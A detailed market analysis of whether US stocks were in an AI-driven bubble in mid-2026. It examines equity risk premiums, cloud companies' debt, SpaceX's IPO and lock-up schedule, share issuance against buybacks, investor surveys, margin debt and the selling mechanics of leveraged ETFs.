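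CAPE avoids that problem because it lets analysts compare inflation-adjusted earnings with an inflation-adjusted bond yield. alphasteve's *Is the equity cushion gone, or just redefined?* (2026), a post on a personal website, uses this method and gives a premium of 1.35 percentage points in June, about half the long-run average of 2.57. The post also gives a negative premium based on forward earnings, but the 3.9% earnings yield it uses implies a P/E of about 26, which is close to the market's P/E on past earnings and well above its forward P/E.

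Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, estimates the equity risk premium from share prices and forecasts of the cash companies will pay out. He calculates the return that would make those payments worth today's price, then subtracts the Treasury yield. His estimate for the start of 2026 was 4.23%. Deep Store's *Market-implied equity risk premium* (2026), a copy of his monthly data, lists 4.36% for 1 May. The May figure was lower than in about 85% of the months since September 2008, but the monthly data doesn't cover the dot-com bubble.

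| Estimate | What it compares with bonds | Premium in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| National Bank of Canada, August | Forecast earnings over the next year | below 0 |
| Yardeni's method, at 28 August P/E and mid-August ten-year yield | Forecast earnings over the next year | about 0.4 |
| alphasteve, June | Average earnings over the past ten years | 1.35 |
| Damodaran, 1 May | Forecast payouts, including their growth | 4.36 |

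The numbers differ mainly because Damodaran's method counts future growth and the others don't. His premium is a fair estimate only if analysts' growth forecasts are fair too, and the dispute over those forecasts is the same as the one over whether this is a valuation bubble or an earnings bubble. Comparing each measure with its own past is more useful. The Fed's staff, who compare forward earnings with long-term interest rates, wrote in July that the premium had been lower in recent history only during the dot-com bubble. The index provider MSCI (2026) also found the lowest premium since that era. Every one of these measures that goes back to 2000 shows that shares offered unusually little extra return over bonds in mid-2026.

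### Who borrowed to build data centres

Higher rates also make borrowers pay more interest, and AI companies were borrowing much more than before. SIFMA, the trade association of American investment banks and brokers, counts the bonds sold by four large cloud companies.

| Company | Bonds sold in 2025 | Bonds sold in 2026, to 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $22.5 billion | $45.0 billion |
| Amazon | $15.0 billion | $62.0 billion |
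| Meta | $30.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Oracle | $25.8 billion | $25.0 billion |
| **Total** | **$93.3 billion** | **$157.0 billion** |

The monthly pace of borrowing in 2026 was about two and a half times that of 2025. AI construction was the main new use of the money, though companies also borrow to repay old debts. Trading Economics cites estimates that AI companies would issue $1.5 trillion of bonds in 2026, nearly ten times what these four had sold by late August. Those estimates must either cover many more companies or be too high.

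A company that sells a bond pays the government's yield plus a credit spread, the extra return lenders want for the risk that it won't repay. At mid-August yields, even a very safe company had to pay more than 4.7% to borrow for ten years and more than 5.2% for thirty. Credit spreads were generally very low, but those of the large cloud companies had widened relative to those of other sound borrowers, according to the Federal Reserve minutes. This suggests that lenders had begun to worry about how much the cloud companies were borrowing.

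The direct cost of higher rates was still small. Most corporate bonds pay a fixed rate, so a rise in yields affects only new borrowing. An extra half-point on all $157 billion would cost the four companies together about $0.8 billion a year. Lenders' willingness to keep lending mattered more. FTSE Russell calculated that, by the end of July, estimated free cash flow was negative at four of the five largest American cloud companies. Those companies had to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep building.

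SIFMA concludes that debt is not yet excessive. At the median company in the S&P 500's information technology sector, the cash left after capital expenditure was 14.7 times the interest bill. However, that sector doesn't include Alphabet, Amazon or Meta, which sold 84% of the bonds in SIFMA's table. The median also describes a typical technology company, which isn't building enormous data centres.

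SIFMA's claim that technology companies haven't shifted disproportionately towards debt is also doubtful. By its own figures, the technology sector's share of corporate bond sales rose from 9.3% in 2025 to 13.5% in the first eight months of 2026.

Alphabet and Amazon could still pay their interest despite negative free cash flow, because either company could stop building and have plenty of cash. Its suppliers would then lose orders, so a shortage of credit could hurt even chipmakers that have little debt. In Dalio's account, borrowers who need cash sell shares. A cloud company that needs cash is more likely to cancel orders, which would end an earnings bubble by reducing profits.

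Some of the debt is harder to see. A company can sell a data centre and rent it back, or commit to buying computing capacity for years, even if it stops needing it. SIFMA notes that such purchase contracts don't necessarily appear on the balance sheet. Smaller AI companies also borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system. At the Fed's July meeting, a few officials pointed to loans for AI construction from non-bank lenders and regional banks. Investors in some private credit funds were already asking to withdraw more of their money in the second quarter. If those funds ran short of cash, they would have to lend less, and the borrowers with the weakest finances would be affected first.

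### When yields rise because growth is strong

Higher yields don't always lower share prices, because the price in the formula above depends on the gap between required return and growth. If the required return rises from 7% to 7.5% and growth rises from 5% to 5.5%, the gap is still two points and the share is still worth $100.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument to G20 finance ministers. According to Kroll, he said that long-term yields had risen at least partly because of a stronger growth outlook and exceptional demand for capital to invest in AI. Investment in AI-related equipment and software had grown by nearly 20% in a year, by Warsh's figures. The rise in yields between the Fed's June and July meetings came from real yields, meaning yields after expected inflation, while investors' long-term inflation expectations barely moved, as would happen in a rush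 to invest.

Real yields rise when investors expect stronger growth, but also when they worry about government debt, which passed $40 trillion in August, or expect the Fed to tighten. The Fed's staff attributed the June–July rise partly to statements from the Fed that investors found stricter than expected, while the economic outlook had changed little. The staff's own growth forecast had weakened slightly. *Bond Market Update* (2026), a market commentary of 17 August, attributed the weakness of 30-year bonds to persistent inflation, government deficits and uncertainty about AI spending. Growth probably explains some of the increase in yields, but the evidence from June and July doesn't support it as the main cause.

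Even if Bessent is right, faster economic growth might not help AI stocks, because their prices already depended on very high expectations. Analysts forecast that the technology sector's earnings per share would grow by more than 40% over the next twelve months, according to FXStreet. For growth to offset higher yields, AI companies' profits would have to beat what investors already expect. If AI makes hospitals and banks more productive but competition keeps the price of AI services low, the economy could grow faster and interest rates could rise while most of the extra profit goes to other companies.

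Share prices in August seemed to fit the growth explanation. The S&P 500 reached a record high while yields were near their peaks for the year. Technology shares returned 6.2% that month, while utilities, which many investors hold for their steady dividends, lost 4.8%. Investors who expected AI to raise profits would have behaved this way, but so would the buyers Dalio complains about, who pay no attention to price.

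## Issuance data: how many new shares were reaching the market in mid-2026

Companies raised $307.7 billion on American stock exchanges in the first half of 2026 by selling shares and securities that convert into shares, according to S&P Global (2026). That was more than twice as much as a year earlier. They probably spent more than that buying back their own shares. Dalio claims that a surge of new shares can end a bubble. Both figures matter for that claim because issuance takes cash from investors and buybacks return it. A surge of issuance also suggests that insiders think it is a good price to sell at.

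Lichtenberg quotes Dalio as saying on the podcast, "There's almost nothing that's easier to produce than stock." His example is a start-up that raises $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, giving the new investors 5% of the company. If the founder owns the rest, that stake is worth $950 million on paper, though investors have paid only $50 million. If the founder then wants to sell 20% of the company at the same valuation, buyers would have to pay $200 million, four times what the company raised.

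The same arithmetic applies to the giant AI listings of 2026, with a thousand times the money. A company worth $1 trillion that sells 5% of its shares in an IPO raises $50 billion. If the end of a lock-up later frees another 20%, that adds $200 billion of potential supply at the same price. Sales of those shares aren't strictly issuance, because the shares already exist and the company gets none of the money, but buyers need just as much cash for them as for new shares.

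### SpaceX's IPO

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its initial public offering on 11 June by selling 555.6 million shares at $135 each, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). The previous record was the $29.4 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 83.3 million shares, which brought the proceeds to about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). S&P Global counts $86.2 billion, the number of shares multiplied by the price, so the company's figure probably leaves out some fees.

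The offer price valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record (2026). SpaceX sold about 4.2% of its shares, or 4.9% including those the banks bought under their option, which is why some reports give 4% and others 5%.

SpaceX counts as an AI stock because in February 2026 it took over xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok and already owned the social network X. In May it also agreed to provide computing capacity to Anthropic, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Manuel (2026) in *SpaceX Files Its S-1*. SpaceX planned to use about $20 billion of the IPO money to repay old debts of X and xAI, and the rest for AI computing, rockets and satellite internet, according to *SpaceX’s biggest-ever IPO just grew to $85.7 billion raised* (2026).

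Days after the IPO, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, for $60 billion in its own stock (TechCrunch, 2026). The purchase raises no cash, but it creates new shares that Cursor's owners may later sell. Dalio's remark about how easy stock is to produce applies even more to this deal than to the IPO.

SpaceX's share price rose 19% on the first day of trading and passed $201 within a week, briefly valuing the company at about $2.7 trillion. It fell below the offer price in mid-July and reached about $111 later that month, according to Morningstar's *Why SpaceX’s earnings will likely be followed by a wave of stock sales*. It was still below the offer price in early August. The drop from $201 to $111 illustrates Dalio's distinction between wealth and money. It erased nearly $1.2 trillion of paper wealth, although investors had paid the company only about $86 billion.

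### The lock-up

SpaceX chose to release its insiders' shares from lock-up in stages, rather than all at once after the usual six months, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The table gives the maximum numbers of shares, with dates counted from 11 June.

| Date | Shares freed, at most |
|---|---|
| 6 August 2026, two trading days after the first results | 912 million |
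| 20 August | 319 million |
| September, in three stages | 707 million |
| October, in two stages | 657 million |
| After the third-quarter results | 1.3 billion |
| December | 798 million |
| 2027, in six stages | 1.8 billion |
| June 2027 | 6.4 billion (Musk's entire holding) |

By 20 August, nearly 1.9 billion SpaceX shares could be traded, about three times as many as the company and its banks had sold in June. The 912 million that became tradable on 6 August were worth about $101 billion at July's low of $111 a share, more than the IPO had raised.

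Insiders could have sold another 456 million shares on 6 August if the price had been at least $175.50, 30% above the offer price, on five of the ten trading days up to the results. The price was far lower, so those shares stayed locked up until December. Morningstar's article gives their release date as 20 August, but the filing's table lists the smaller number for that day.

The end of a lock-up lets shareholders sell but doesn't require them to. Nicolas Owens, who covers SpaceX for Morningstar, expected most of the freed shares to reach the market because their owners had bought cheaply and held them for years. He also thought anticipation of these sales might explain much of July's fall in the price. That is possible, but the lock-up schedule had been public since before the IPO, so buyers at $135 could already have taken it into account. Investors also had other reasons to sell, such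 as S&P's projection that SpaceX would spend more cash than it earned until at least the end of 2029. Schultz estimated that expiring lock-ups explained only a modest part of the fall in internet shares in 2000.

Index funds will buy some of the freed shares automatically. These funds hold companies in proportion to their market value, and many indexes count only the shares that are free to trade. On 22 July the Invesco QQQ fund, which tracks 100 large Nasdaq companies, owned $4.57 billion of SpaceX stock, just under 1% of its portfolio. If the number of tradable shares triples and the price stays the same, the fund needs about $9 billion more. Unless investors put new money into the fund, it has to sell other shares to pay for them, mostly shares in technology companies. Index funds therefore reduce the selling pressure on SpaceX by spreading it to the rest of the market.

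### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for IPOs by June. A confidential filing lets a company send its draft prospectus to the regulator without publishing it, so investors did not yet know how many shares either company would sell, at what price, or with what lock-up.

Lichtenberg reported in August that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation close to $1 trillion and a listing as early as October. Some analysts valued OpenAI at more than $1 trillion, but its planned listing had already slipped from late 2026 towards 2027. Neither company had sold shares to the public by the end of August. Their IPOs were a trigger that investors could anticipate, but either company could still postpone its listing.

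Press reports suggested that both might sell only about 4% of their shares, as SpaceX had, according to interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO*. If each were valued at $1 trillion, the sales would raise $80 billion in total, a little less than SpaceX raised. Later releases that increased the proportion of tradable shares from 4% to the usual 20% at all three companies would add about $600 billion of potential supply, with SpaceX valued at its offer price and the other two at $1 trillion each. That is nearly twice what all companies raised on American exchanges in the first half of the year.

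### IPOs, follow-on offerings and Alphabet

S&P Global's total for the first half of 2026 was the second-highest for any first half since at least 2001, after $376.1 billion in 2021. The table breaks down the 2026 total and lists the largest share sales by AI companies.

| Type of sale | Number | Raised | Largest sales by AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPOs, excluding SPACs | 74 | $129.9 billion | SpaceX $86.2 billion, Cerebras $6.4 billion |
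| SPACs | 118 | $23.4 billion | none |
| Follow-on offerings | 354 | $112.4 billion | Alphabet $20.7 billion, SanDisk $3.2 billion |
| Convertible securities | 39 | $41.9 billion | Alphabet $19.3 billion, Oracle $5.0 billion, Super Micro $3.8 billion |
| **Total** | **585** | **$307.7 billion** | **$144.6 billion** |

Six AI companies thus accounted for 47% of the money. Cerebras makes AI chips, SanDisk makes memory, and Super Micro builds servers.

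Other firms' totals for IPOs are lower. Renaissance Capital (2026) counts 48 IPOs that raised $104.8 billion in the second quarter, and its quarterly review counts 34 that raised $9.9 billion in the first. The accounting firm PwC counts $135.3 billion for the first half of the year, as reported by D'Ascenzo (2026). Both firms' totals leave out the extra shares that SpaceX's banks bought, and Renaissance Capital's also leave out SPACs.

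Alphabet's sale was in some ways more surprising than SpaceX's. Google's parent had generated huge amounts of cash for years, and it had not sold stock in over two decades, according to Total Telecom. In June it arranged offerings of up to $90 billion, which Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) describes:

- $20.7 billion of ordinary shares
- $19.3 billion of preferred shares that must later convert into ordinary ones
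- $10 billion of ordinary shares for Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett built
- up to $40 billion of ordinary shares that Alphabet can sell gradually at the market price

Alphabet planned to use the $40 billion programme mainly for taxes due when employees receive shares as pay, although headlines presented all the money Alphabet was raising as funding for AI. The $40 billion from the two public offerings was for general purposes, including AI data centres, and equalled more than a fifth of the $180–190 billion that Alphabet then expected to invest in 2026.

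Investors absorbed the shares easily. Alphabet had to discount its shares by only 1.8% from the latest market price, and the S&P 500 later reached a record high in August. If new supply was draining cash from the market, the effect wasn't yet visible in the index.

### Buybacks and net issuance

Companies in the S&P 500 spent a record $1.02 trillion on buybacks in the year to September 2025, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025). In the first four months of 2026, they announced $665 billion of buybacks, a record for that period, and the research firm Birinyi Associates expected the total to reach $1.55 trillion by December, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). An announcement permits a company to buy shares but doesn't require it to, so some of these purchases may take years or never happen.

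Subtracting buybacks from the money companies raised gives a rough estimate of net issuance. The next table is based on the assumptions that buybacks continued at the pace of the year to September 2025 and that American shares were worth about $70 trillion in mid-2026.

| | First half of 2026 | Second quarter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raised from share and convertible sales | $308 billion | $227 billion |
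| Buybacks | $510 billion | $255 billion |
| **Net issuance** | **−$202 billion** | **−$28 billion** |
| As a share of market value | −0.3% | about zero |

Companies were therefore still reducing the supply of shares over the half-year, but by the second quarter they had almost stopped. If they bought back shares at the $1.55 trillion pace, net issuance in the second quarter would have been about −$160 billion. But the table leaves out Berkshire's $10 billion and the $60 billion of SpaceX stock promised to Cursor's owners, which together would turn its second-quarter figure positive. It also omits cash takeovers, which remove shares from the market, and stock given to employees, which adds shares.

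Even gross issuance was small relative to the market. At the first-half pace, companies would sell shares and convertibles worth about 0.9% of market value in a year, compared with about 6% for new common shares in 1929.

Lamont's *We are Not in an AI Bubble* puts net issuance at −0.9% of market value for the year to November 2025, or very roughly −$500 billion, compared with above 5% at the peak in 2000 and above 2% in 2021. These figures can't be compared directly with those in the table, because Lamont's measure must include more than cash sales. The market was worth roughly $50 trillion in 2021, so 2% of it was about $1 trillion. Companies raised only $376.1 billion in the first half of that year, and twice that amount is still less than $1 trillion, even before subtracting buybacks.

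Lamont may be counting the full value of each newly listed company, including the shares insiders keep. If so, SpaceX alone would add about 2.5% of market value and move his measure from −0.9% to around +1.6%, not far below the 2021 peak. The IPO adds only about 0.1% if one counts just the cash it raised. The cash raised is a better measure of how much money buyers have to find today, while the full value is closer to what they may have to find once every lock-up has ended.

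### Lamont's four conditions

Lamont looks for four conditions before he calls a market a bubble, and names them after the four horsemen of the Apocalypse. The first is **overvaluation**, judged by historical norms and expert opinion. The second is **bubble beliefs**, meaning that unusually many investors say prices are too high but will probably keep rising. The third is **issuance**, meaning that companies sell unusually many shares and buy back unusually few. The fourth is **inflows**, meaning that unusually many new investors enter the market.

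All four were present in 1999 and 2000. In December 2025, Lamont considered overvaluation plausible and saw bubble beliefs and inflows, but not issuance. He gives extra weight to overvaluation and issuance because they are easier to measure and compare over time, so he concluded there was no bubble. In his view, companies are "smart money," and they weren't selling shares. "Maybe I should say there's not a bubble yet," he told Fortune (2026) in February.

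Lamont also listed what investors might see in a full-blown AI bubble. By August 2026 the results were mixed.

| Lamont's example | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least one IPO every business day, many doubling on the first day | About three a week in the first half, excluding SPACs, with an average first-day gain of 19% |
| SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic all go public | SpaceX listed in June, the other two had filed |
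| The Magnificent Seven issue $1 trillion of new shares | Alphabet sold $50 billion, including convertibles, and could sell $40 billion more |
| The Nasdaq 100 index doubles in a year | S&P 500 technology shares returned 22.9% in eight months |
| CAPE of 80 | About 42 |

In June Lamont became more worried, but mainly for reasons other than issuance. *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his finding that monthly returns were varying unusually widely from share to share. This dispersion averages 7.6% in his data on world stock markets since 1995. It reached 15.0% in April 2026 and 15.6% in May, and only December 1999 and February 2000 were higher. In May, Micron rose 87.8% and the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix rose 78.6%. Each had started the month at less than 1% of the world index, but together they produced 17% of its gain.

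The same month, he argued that 2026 also resembled 1999 in analysts' growth forecasts. Since 1985 analysts have on average predicted earnings growth of 13% a year for the S&P 500, but companies have delivered about 7%.

Lamont still declined to call the market a bubble. High dispersion may mean that investors are speculating, or that AI has changed what different companies are worth. He had long described the big technology companies' AI spending as a "rational gamble", comparable to drilling for oil.

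His next update compared SpaceX's IPO with the first American IPO to set off a mania, the sale of shares in the Bank of the United States on 4 July 1791. In *America's first bubble*, Lamont (2026) recounts how rights to those shares rose from $25 to $200 within about a month, before a collapse and the Panic of 1792. Buyers in 1791 initially paid only a small part of the full share price, and many borrowed even that. In 2026, fund companies launched at least 11 leveraged ETFs tied to SpaceX alone immediately after its IPO. Lamont found the resemblance worrying but wrote that he wasn't necessarily predicting a crash.

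The judgement that the missing condition had been met comes from Lichtenberg, who wrote in August that issuance was "no longer theoretical" and linked it to Dalio's warning. Neither update makes that claim. Lamont's own test requires unusually low buybacks as well as unusually high issuance, and by that standard the condition was at most half met.

### A few giant sales or a broad wave

SpaceX accounted for 56% of the money raised in American IPOs in the first half of 2026. The number of IPOs, excluding SPACs, fell to 74 from 102 a year earlier. Ritter counted 476 in all of 1999. Critics of the comparison with 2000 can fairly say that a few enormous companies went public but IPOs were otherwise scarce.

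How much this matters depends on why one tracks issuance. One worry is that new shares will use up buyers' cash, and an $86 billion sale by one company uses as much as a hundred sales of $860 million each. Issuance can also be a sign that insiders think their shares are overpriced, but one company's sale is much weaker evidence of that than a hundred separate decisions to sell, because a single company may have its own reasons. The 2026 figures therefore support the worry about supply better than they support the idea that companies in general were taking advantage of high share prices.

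SPACs were an exception to the quiet, making up 61.5% of all IPOs in the first half. That was slightly more than in the boom of early 2021 and the highest first-half share in at least 25 years. Since SPACs raise money before choosing a business to buy, a rush of them suggests that investors' enthusiasm extends well beyond the AI giants. However, SPACs raised $23.4 billion, far less than SpaceX did.

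Capital Economics, a research firm, took the total more seriously. At the time of the SpaceX IPO, it noted that gross issuance had surged towards the end of the last three major stock market booms and peaked at about the same time as share prices. It concluded that a boom with surging issuance tends to be months, not years, from its end. Three booms are a small sample, and gross issuance doesn't subtract the large buybacks of 2026.

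### What the money is for

A company may also sell shares to build something worthwhile. Whether this lowers the value of each share depends on how the investment turns out. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and sells 10 more for $100 to pay for a data centre. If the data centre turns out to be worth $100, the company is worth $1,100 and each of its 110 shares is still worth $10. If the data centre turns out to be worth only $45, each share is worth $9.50.

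This argument works fairly well for Alphabet, which was spending more cash than it brought in and would have needed money even if its managers thought the share price was low. Berkshire's purchase is also hard to reconcile with Dalio's description of buyers who ignore price, because Berkshire is known for avoiding expensive shares. The argument works less well for SpaceX, which set aside nearly a quarter of its proceeds to repay old debts.

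An IPO can finance a useful data centre and still make older shares harder to sell. The company pays the money it raises to chipmakers, builders and power companies, and only part of it returns to investors, through buybacks, dividends or workers' savings. The investment trusts of 1929, by contrast, put the money they raised straight back into shares.

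## Surveys, holdings and spending data: the gauge's other measures in mid-2026

In February 2021, new buyers had the highest reading of the six measures in Dalio's gauge, and forward purchases had the lowest. By summer 2026 that order had probably reversed. Individual investors' net purchases of American shares were the smallest since the pandemic, while several of the largest cloud companies were spending more cash than they brought in. Professional fund managers were unusually optimistic, and investors owed their brokers a record amount. Bridgewater has published no 2026 percentiles for these measures, so the evidence comes from brokers, banks and survey firms, whose figures can't be converted into gauge readings.

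### New buyers

In the four weeks to about 10 July, individual investors bought only $13 billion more in American shares than they sold, according to Vanda Research, a firm that tracks their trades. 李's *标普500被“抛弃”！美股散户净流入跌至疫情后新低* reports that this was the lowest figure since the pandemic. These investors were selling almost as much as they bought, moving from energy and silver to software, then to chips, then to SpaceX and other space companies after SpaceX's IPO in June. An analyst at the broker eToro thought they might be waiting for chip shares to get cheaper.

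The caution lasted through August. An index of the holdings and trades of Charles Schwab's clients fell 3.9% that month as clients sold some shares after early gains, according to Axios' *Retail investors were less bullish in August* (2026). Many switched from single companies to exchange-traded funds (ETFs). Schwab strategists Sonders and Gordon (2026) note in *The Way You Make Me Feel* that individual investors had been cutting back for several months while mutual funds stayed bullish. The pattern had been roughly the reverse a year earlier.

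Fund flows give a different impression. Investors put more than $28 billion into American chip and memory ETFs in July even though the shares in those funds were falling, according to RBC Direct Investing's *ETF Trends from the RBC Capital Markets Trading Floor*. That is more than twice Vanda's figure for individuals' net purchases of all American shares in the four weeks before. Both figures can be right, because institutions also buy ETFs. But in one week in mid-August, investors withdrew a net $1.2 billion from technology funds, the largest weekly outflow in seven weeks, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

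Dalio's measure is about first-time buyers of shares, and none of these figures identify them. A first-time buyer's $1,000 looks the same in a fund's accounts as $1,000 from a pensioner moving savings out of a bond. Counts of newly opened brokerage accounts would come closer, although one person can open several.

Sonders and Gordon also report that shares made up a near-record proportion of American households' financial assets at the end of March, slightly more than at the 2000 peak. But this proportion can rise without anyone buying shares. If a household has $60 in shares and $40 in bonds and cash, and its shares gain 50%, shares go from 60% of the total to 69%. The record shows how much households would lose in a crash, but it is weak evidence of new buyers. The trading data make it unlikely that the new-buyers measure was anywhere near the 95th percentile it reached in 2021.

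### What fund managers believed and what they owned

Bank of America surveys professional fund managers every month about the economy, their holdings and their fears. *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August* (Jones, 2026) says that 180 managers with $525 billion answered the August survey between 7 and 13 August. Wallstreetcn gives 203 managers with $581 billion for the same survey. The larger number probably includes managers who answered only the questions about their own region.

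Many of the answers are about being overweight, which means holding more of an asset than the index a manager is measured against. A "net 56% overweight" in shares means overweight managers outnumbered underweight ones by 56 percentage points. The table gives the main results for July and August.

| Question | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cash holding | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| "AI bubble" is the biggest tail risk | 45% | 32% |
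| Owning chip shares is the most crowded trade | 82% | 53% |
| AI spending is the likeliest source of a credit crisis | 48% | 38% |
| No large cloud company will announce a spending cut in 2026 | 61% | 71% |
| The Fed won't raise rates before the November elections | 83% | 72% |

The August cash holding was the sixth-lowest since the survey began in 1998, and the net 56% overweight in shares was the highest since November 2021, shortly before the market peaked. The bank treats cash of 4% or less as a signal to sell, for a reason similar to Dalio's, that optimists have mostly bought already. If the 3.5% average applied to the whole $525 billion, these managers had about $18 billion left to invest. Professionals held down the gauge's sentiment reading in February 2021, but in August 2026 they would have pushed it up. Investment managers also showed more appetite for risk in a separate S&P Global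 survey, whose index rose from 8% in June and July to 24% in August, a seven-month high (Lazzaro, 2026).

The bank also asked managers in July whether AI stocks were in a bubble, and 43% said yes while 48% said no (Baxter, 2026, *Revealed*). In November 2025, 53% had said yes (Jones, *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets*), so belief in a bubble had become less common while share prices rose.

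Most of the 43% of managers who called AI stocks a bubble probably still held them, though the published results don't count how many did both. Managers were still a net 18% overweight in technology in July, down from 26% in June, according to Benzinga's *Optimism on the Economy Is at a Record*. None reported being short the sector (betting on a fall), according to Cyprus Mail (2026). A net 18% could mean that 40% were overweight and 22% underweight, and the 22% might include many who saw a bubble. Even these managers would usually own some technology shares, because being underweight means holding a smaller proportion than the index does. They may have had good reason to keep their shares, given Grantham's warning about impatient clients.

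The wording of a question strongly affects the answers. When asked which phase AI stocks had reached, 52% of the same July respondents chose "boom" and 23% chose "euphoria", where prices reach extremes. So three-quarters put AI stocks in a phase that many people would call a bubble, but well under half accepted the word. The question about tail risks covers unlikely events that would do great damage, so a manager can name an AI bubble without believing that there is one. Managers also choose only one risk, so the fall from 45% to 32% may mean that they worried less about AI or more about bonds. In August, 27% chose a disorderly rise in bond yields, which had moved up to second place.

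Few managers were prepared for a rise in interest rates, the trigger Dalio puts first. In August, 72% expected the Fed not to raise rates before November, but two weeks later, after Warsh's speech at Jackson Hole, market prices implied that a September rise was more likely than not.

### The mood of individual investors

The American Association of Individual Investors (AAII) asks its members every week whether the stock market will rise, stay level or fall over the next six months. Each member gets one vote, as LeCompte explains. In the week to 8 July, 36% expected a rise and 37% a fall. The long-term average is 37.6% for a rise, according to YCharts' *US Investor Sentiment, % Bullish* (2026), and 31% for a fall, according to investingLive's *US stock market sentiment is getting a tad frothy* (2025). So about as many members as usual expected a rise, and more than usual expected a fall.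 On 6 January 2000, near the dot-com peak, a record 75% expected a rise.

Pessimists had outnumbered optimists in all but four weeks since mid-February, and still did at the end of July. The mood may have improved briefly in August. On 13 August, Dow Jones' *SENTIMENT/Gute Laune ohne Übermut bei US-Anlegern* (2026) described American investors as cheerful but not exuberant. Two weeks later, Dow Jones' *SENTIMENT/US-Privatanleger werden immer skeptischer* (2026) reported that AAII members were growing more skeptical of the market.

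AAII members were gloomy, but according to Sonders and Gordon they held almost as much of their money in shares as at the highs of 2018 and 2021. By Dalio's reasoning, their holdings matter more than their mood, because investors who already own so many shares can sell them but can't buy many more, even if they become optimistic.

Other surveys of ordinary Americans have given mixed results. Among Schwab's clients, 47% expected shares to do well in the third quarter, up from 28% in the second, according to InvestmentNews' *Schwab clients turn bullish on US stocks as confidence surges in Q3* (2026). In the University of Michigan's July survey, most consumers expected share prices to be higher in a year. Yet the university's index of consumer confidence fell from 55.2 to 51 in August, in the same week that the stock market set a record, according to SimCorp's *Axioma ROOF Score Highlights*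 (2026). Petrol cost about $4 a gallon, and only 8% of consumers expected their incomes to grow faster than prices.

Composite indices gave conflicting readings. Ned Davis Research's poll of polls had been in its zone of extreme optimism since mid-April. SentimenTrader's Panic/Euphoria Model was far from euphoria, but Sonders and Gordon think the price of petrol, one of its inputs, may have held the reading down.

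All such surveys record what people are willing to say. The AAII's respondents are also members of an investors' association who chose to vote, so they are hardly the inexperienced buyers Dalio is concerned about. The question also leaves out price, so a member who thinks shares are far too expensive but will keep rising until Christmas counts as an optimist, even though Lamont regards that belief as a mark of a bubble. Despite these limitations, the AAII results are very far from those of January 2000.

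### Margin debt and options

American investors owed their brokers $1.42 trillion in May 2026, 53.7% more than a year earlier, according to Charles Schwab. Continuum Economics' *Margin Call* reports that the total reached $1.5 trillion in June. Both figures come from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

Margin debt was at an all-time high relative to the size of the economy, and Sonders and Gordon regard it as perhaps the biggest warning sign they follow. But it was about 2.3% of the value of the S&P 500, in line with the average since 1997, according to Webull. That ratio was a little under 2% in 2000 and about 10% in 1929. The three ratios are not exactly comparable, because the older figures cover only members of the New York Stock Exchange and measure the debt against somewhat different totals.

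Each ratio has a bias. Shares are worth far more relative to the economy than in past decades, so some increase in the debt-to-GDP ratio is to be expected. The ratio of debt to market value makes borrowing look safest when prices are most inflated. If share prices fell by a third before anyone repaid a loan, the same $1.5 trillion of debt would be about 3.5% of the S&P 500's value.

The growth rate partly avoids both problems. Margin debt grew by 80% in the year to March 2000, at an annual rate of up to 63% before the 2007 peak, and at up to 72% in 2021. In May 2026 the rate was 53.7%, lower than all of these but still very fast. Dalio's borrowing measure must have risen a good deal from its low reading of March 2024.

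Margin debt also leaves out much of the borrowing that matters. A rich investor can borrow from a bank against shares, and a hedge fund can use a derivative called a swap to take on the gains and losses of shares it doesn't own. Neither necessarily appears in FINRA's total. Goldman Sachs, which lends to many hedge funds, found in early July that their borrowing relative to their assets had dropped to its lowest level in a year, according to Interactive Brokers. Hedge funds were cutting back after sharp swings in chip shares. That is reassuring about the average fund, but an average can hide large differences between funds, as one fund had shown by the end of the month.

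Dalio's gauge also counts options, which are another substitute for borrowing. Investors bought a record number of call options on the S&P index on 4 August, according to the investment newsletter *Sentiment check* (MarketStack, 2026). This is weak evidence of speculation, because the market has grown for years and cautious investors also buy index calls, for example to keep some chance of gains after selling their shares. The record of early 2021 was in calls on single companies, which are more speculative.

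### How leveraged ETFs add to a fall

Leveraged ETFs held close to $200 billion at the end of July, with much of the money in a few volatile themes such as AI infrastructure and chips, according to S&P Global (2026). On 9 June, these funds and inverse ETFs, which rise when the market falls, together traded a record $90 billion, about half of their total assets, according to *Record Trading Day Reflects Growth of Leveraged ETFs in the Market* (Miller, 2026). In July, *ETFs Just Set a Trading Volume Record* (Roy, 2026) credited leveraged funds with driving trading in all ETFs to a record.

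Dalio objects to the people who buy these funds, but the funds also affect everyone else because they have to sell after a fall. A fund with $100 of investors' money that aims for twice the daily return of an index needs $200 of exposure, meaning shares or derivatives that gain and lose as much as $200 of the index would. If the index falls 10%, the fund loses $20, leaving $180 of exposure and $80 of investors' money. It needs only $160 of exposure to aim for twice the return the next day, so it has to sell $20. After a 10% rise, it has to buy $20.

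The table compares this fund with two others that also start with $100. A negative exposure is a bet on a fall.

| Fund's daily aim | Exposure before | Investors' money after a 10% fall | Exposure after the fall | Exposure needed | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the index | $200 | $80 | $180 | $160 | $20 |
| 3 times the index | $300 | $70 | $270 | $210 | $60 |
| The opposite of the index | −$100 | $110 | −$90 | −$110 | $20 |

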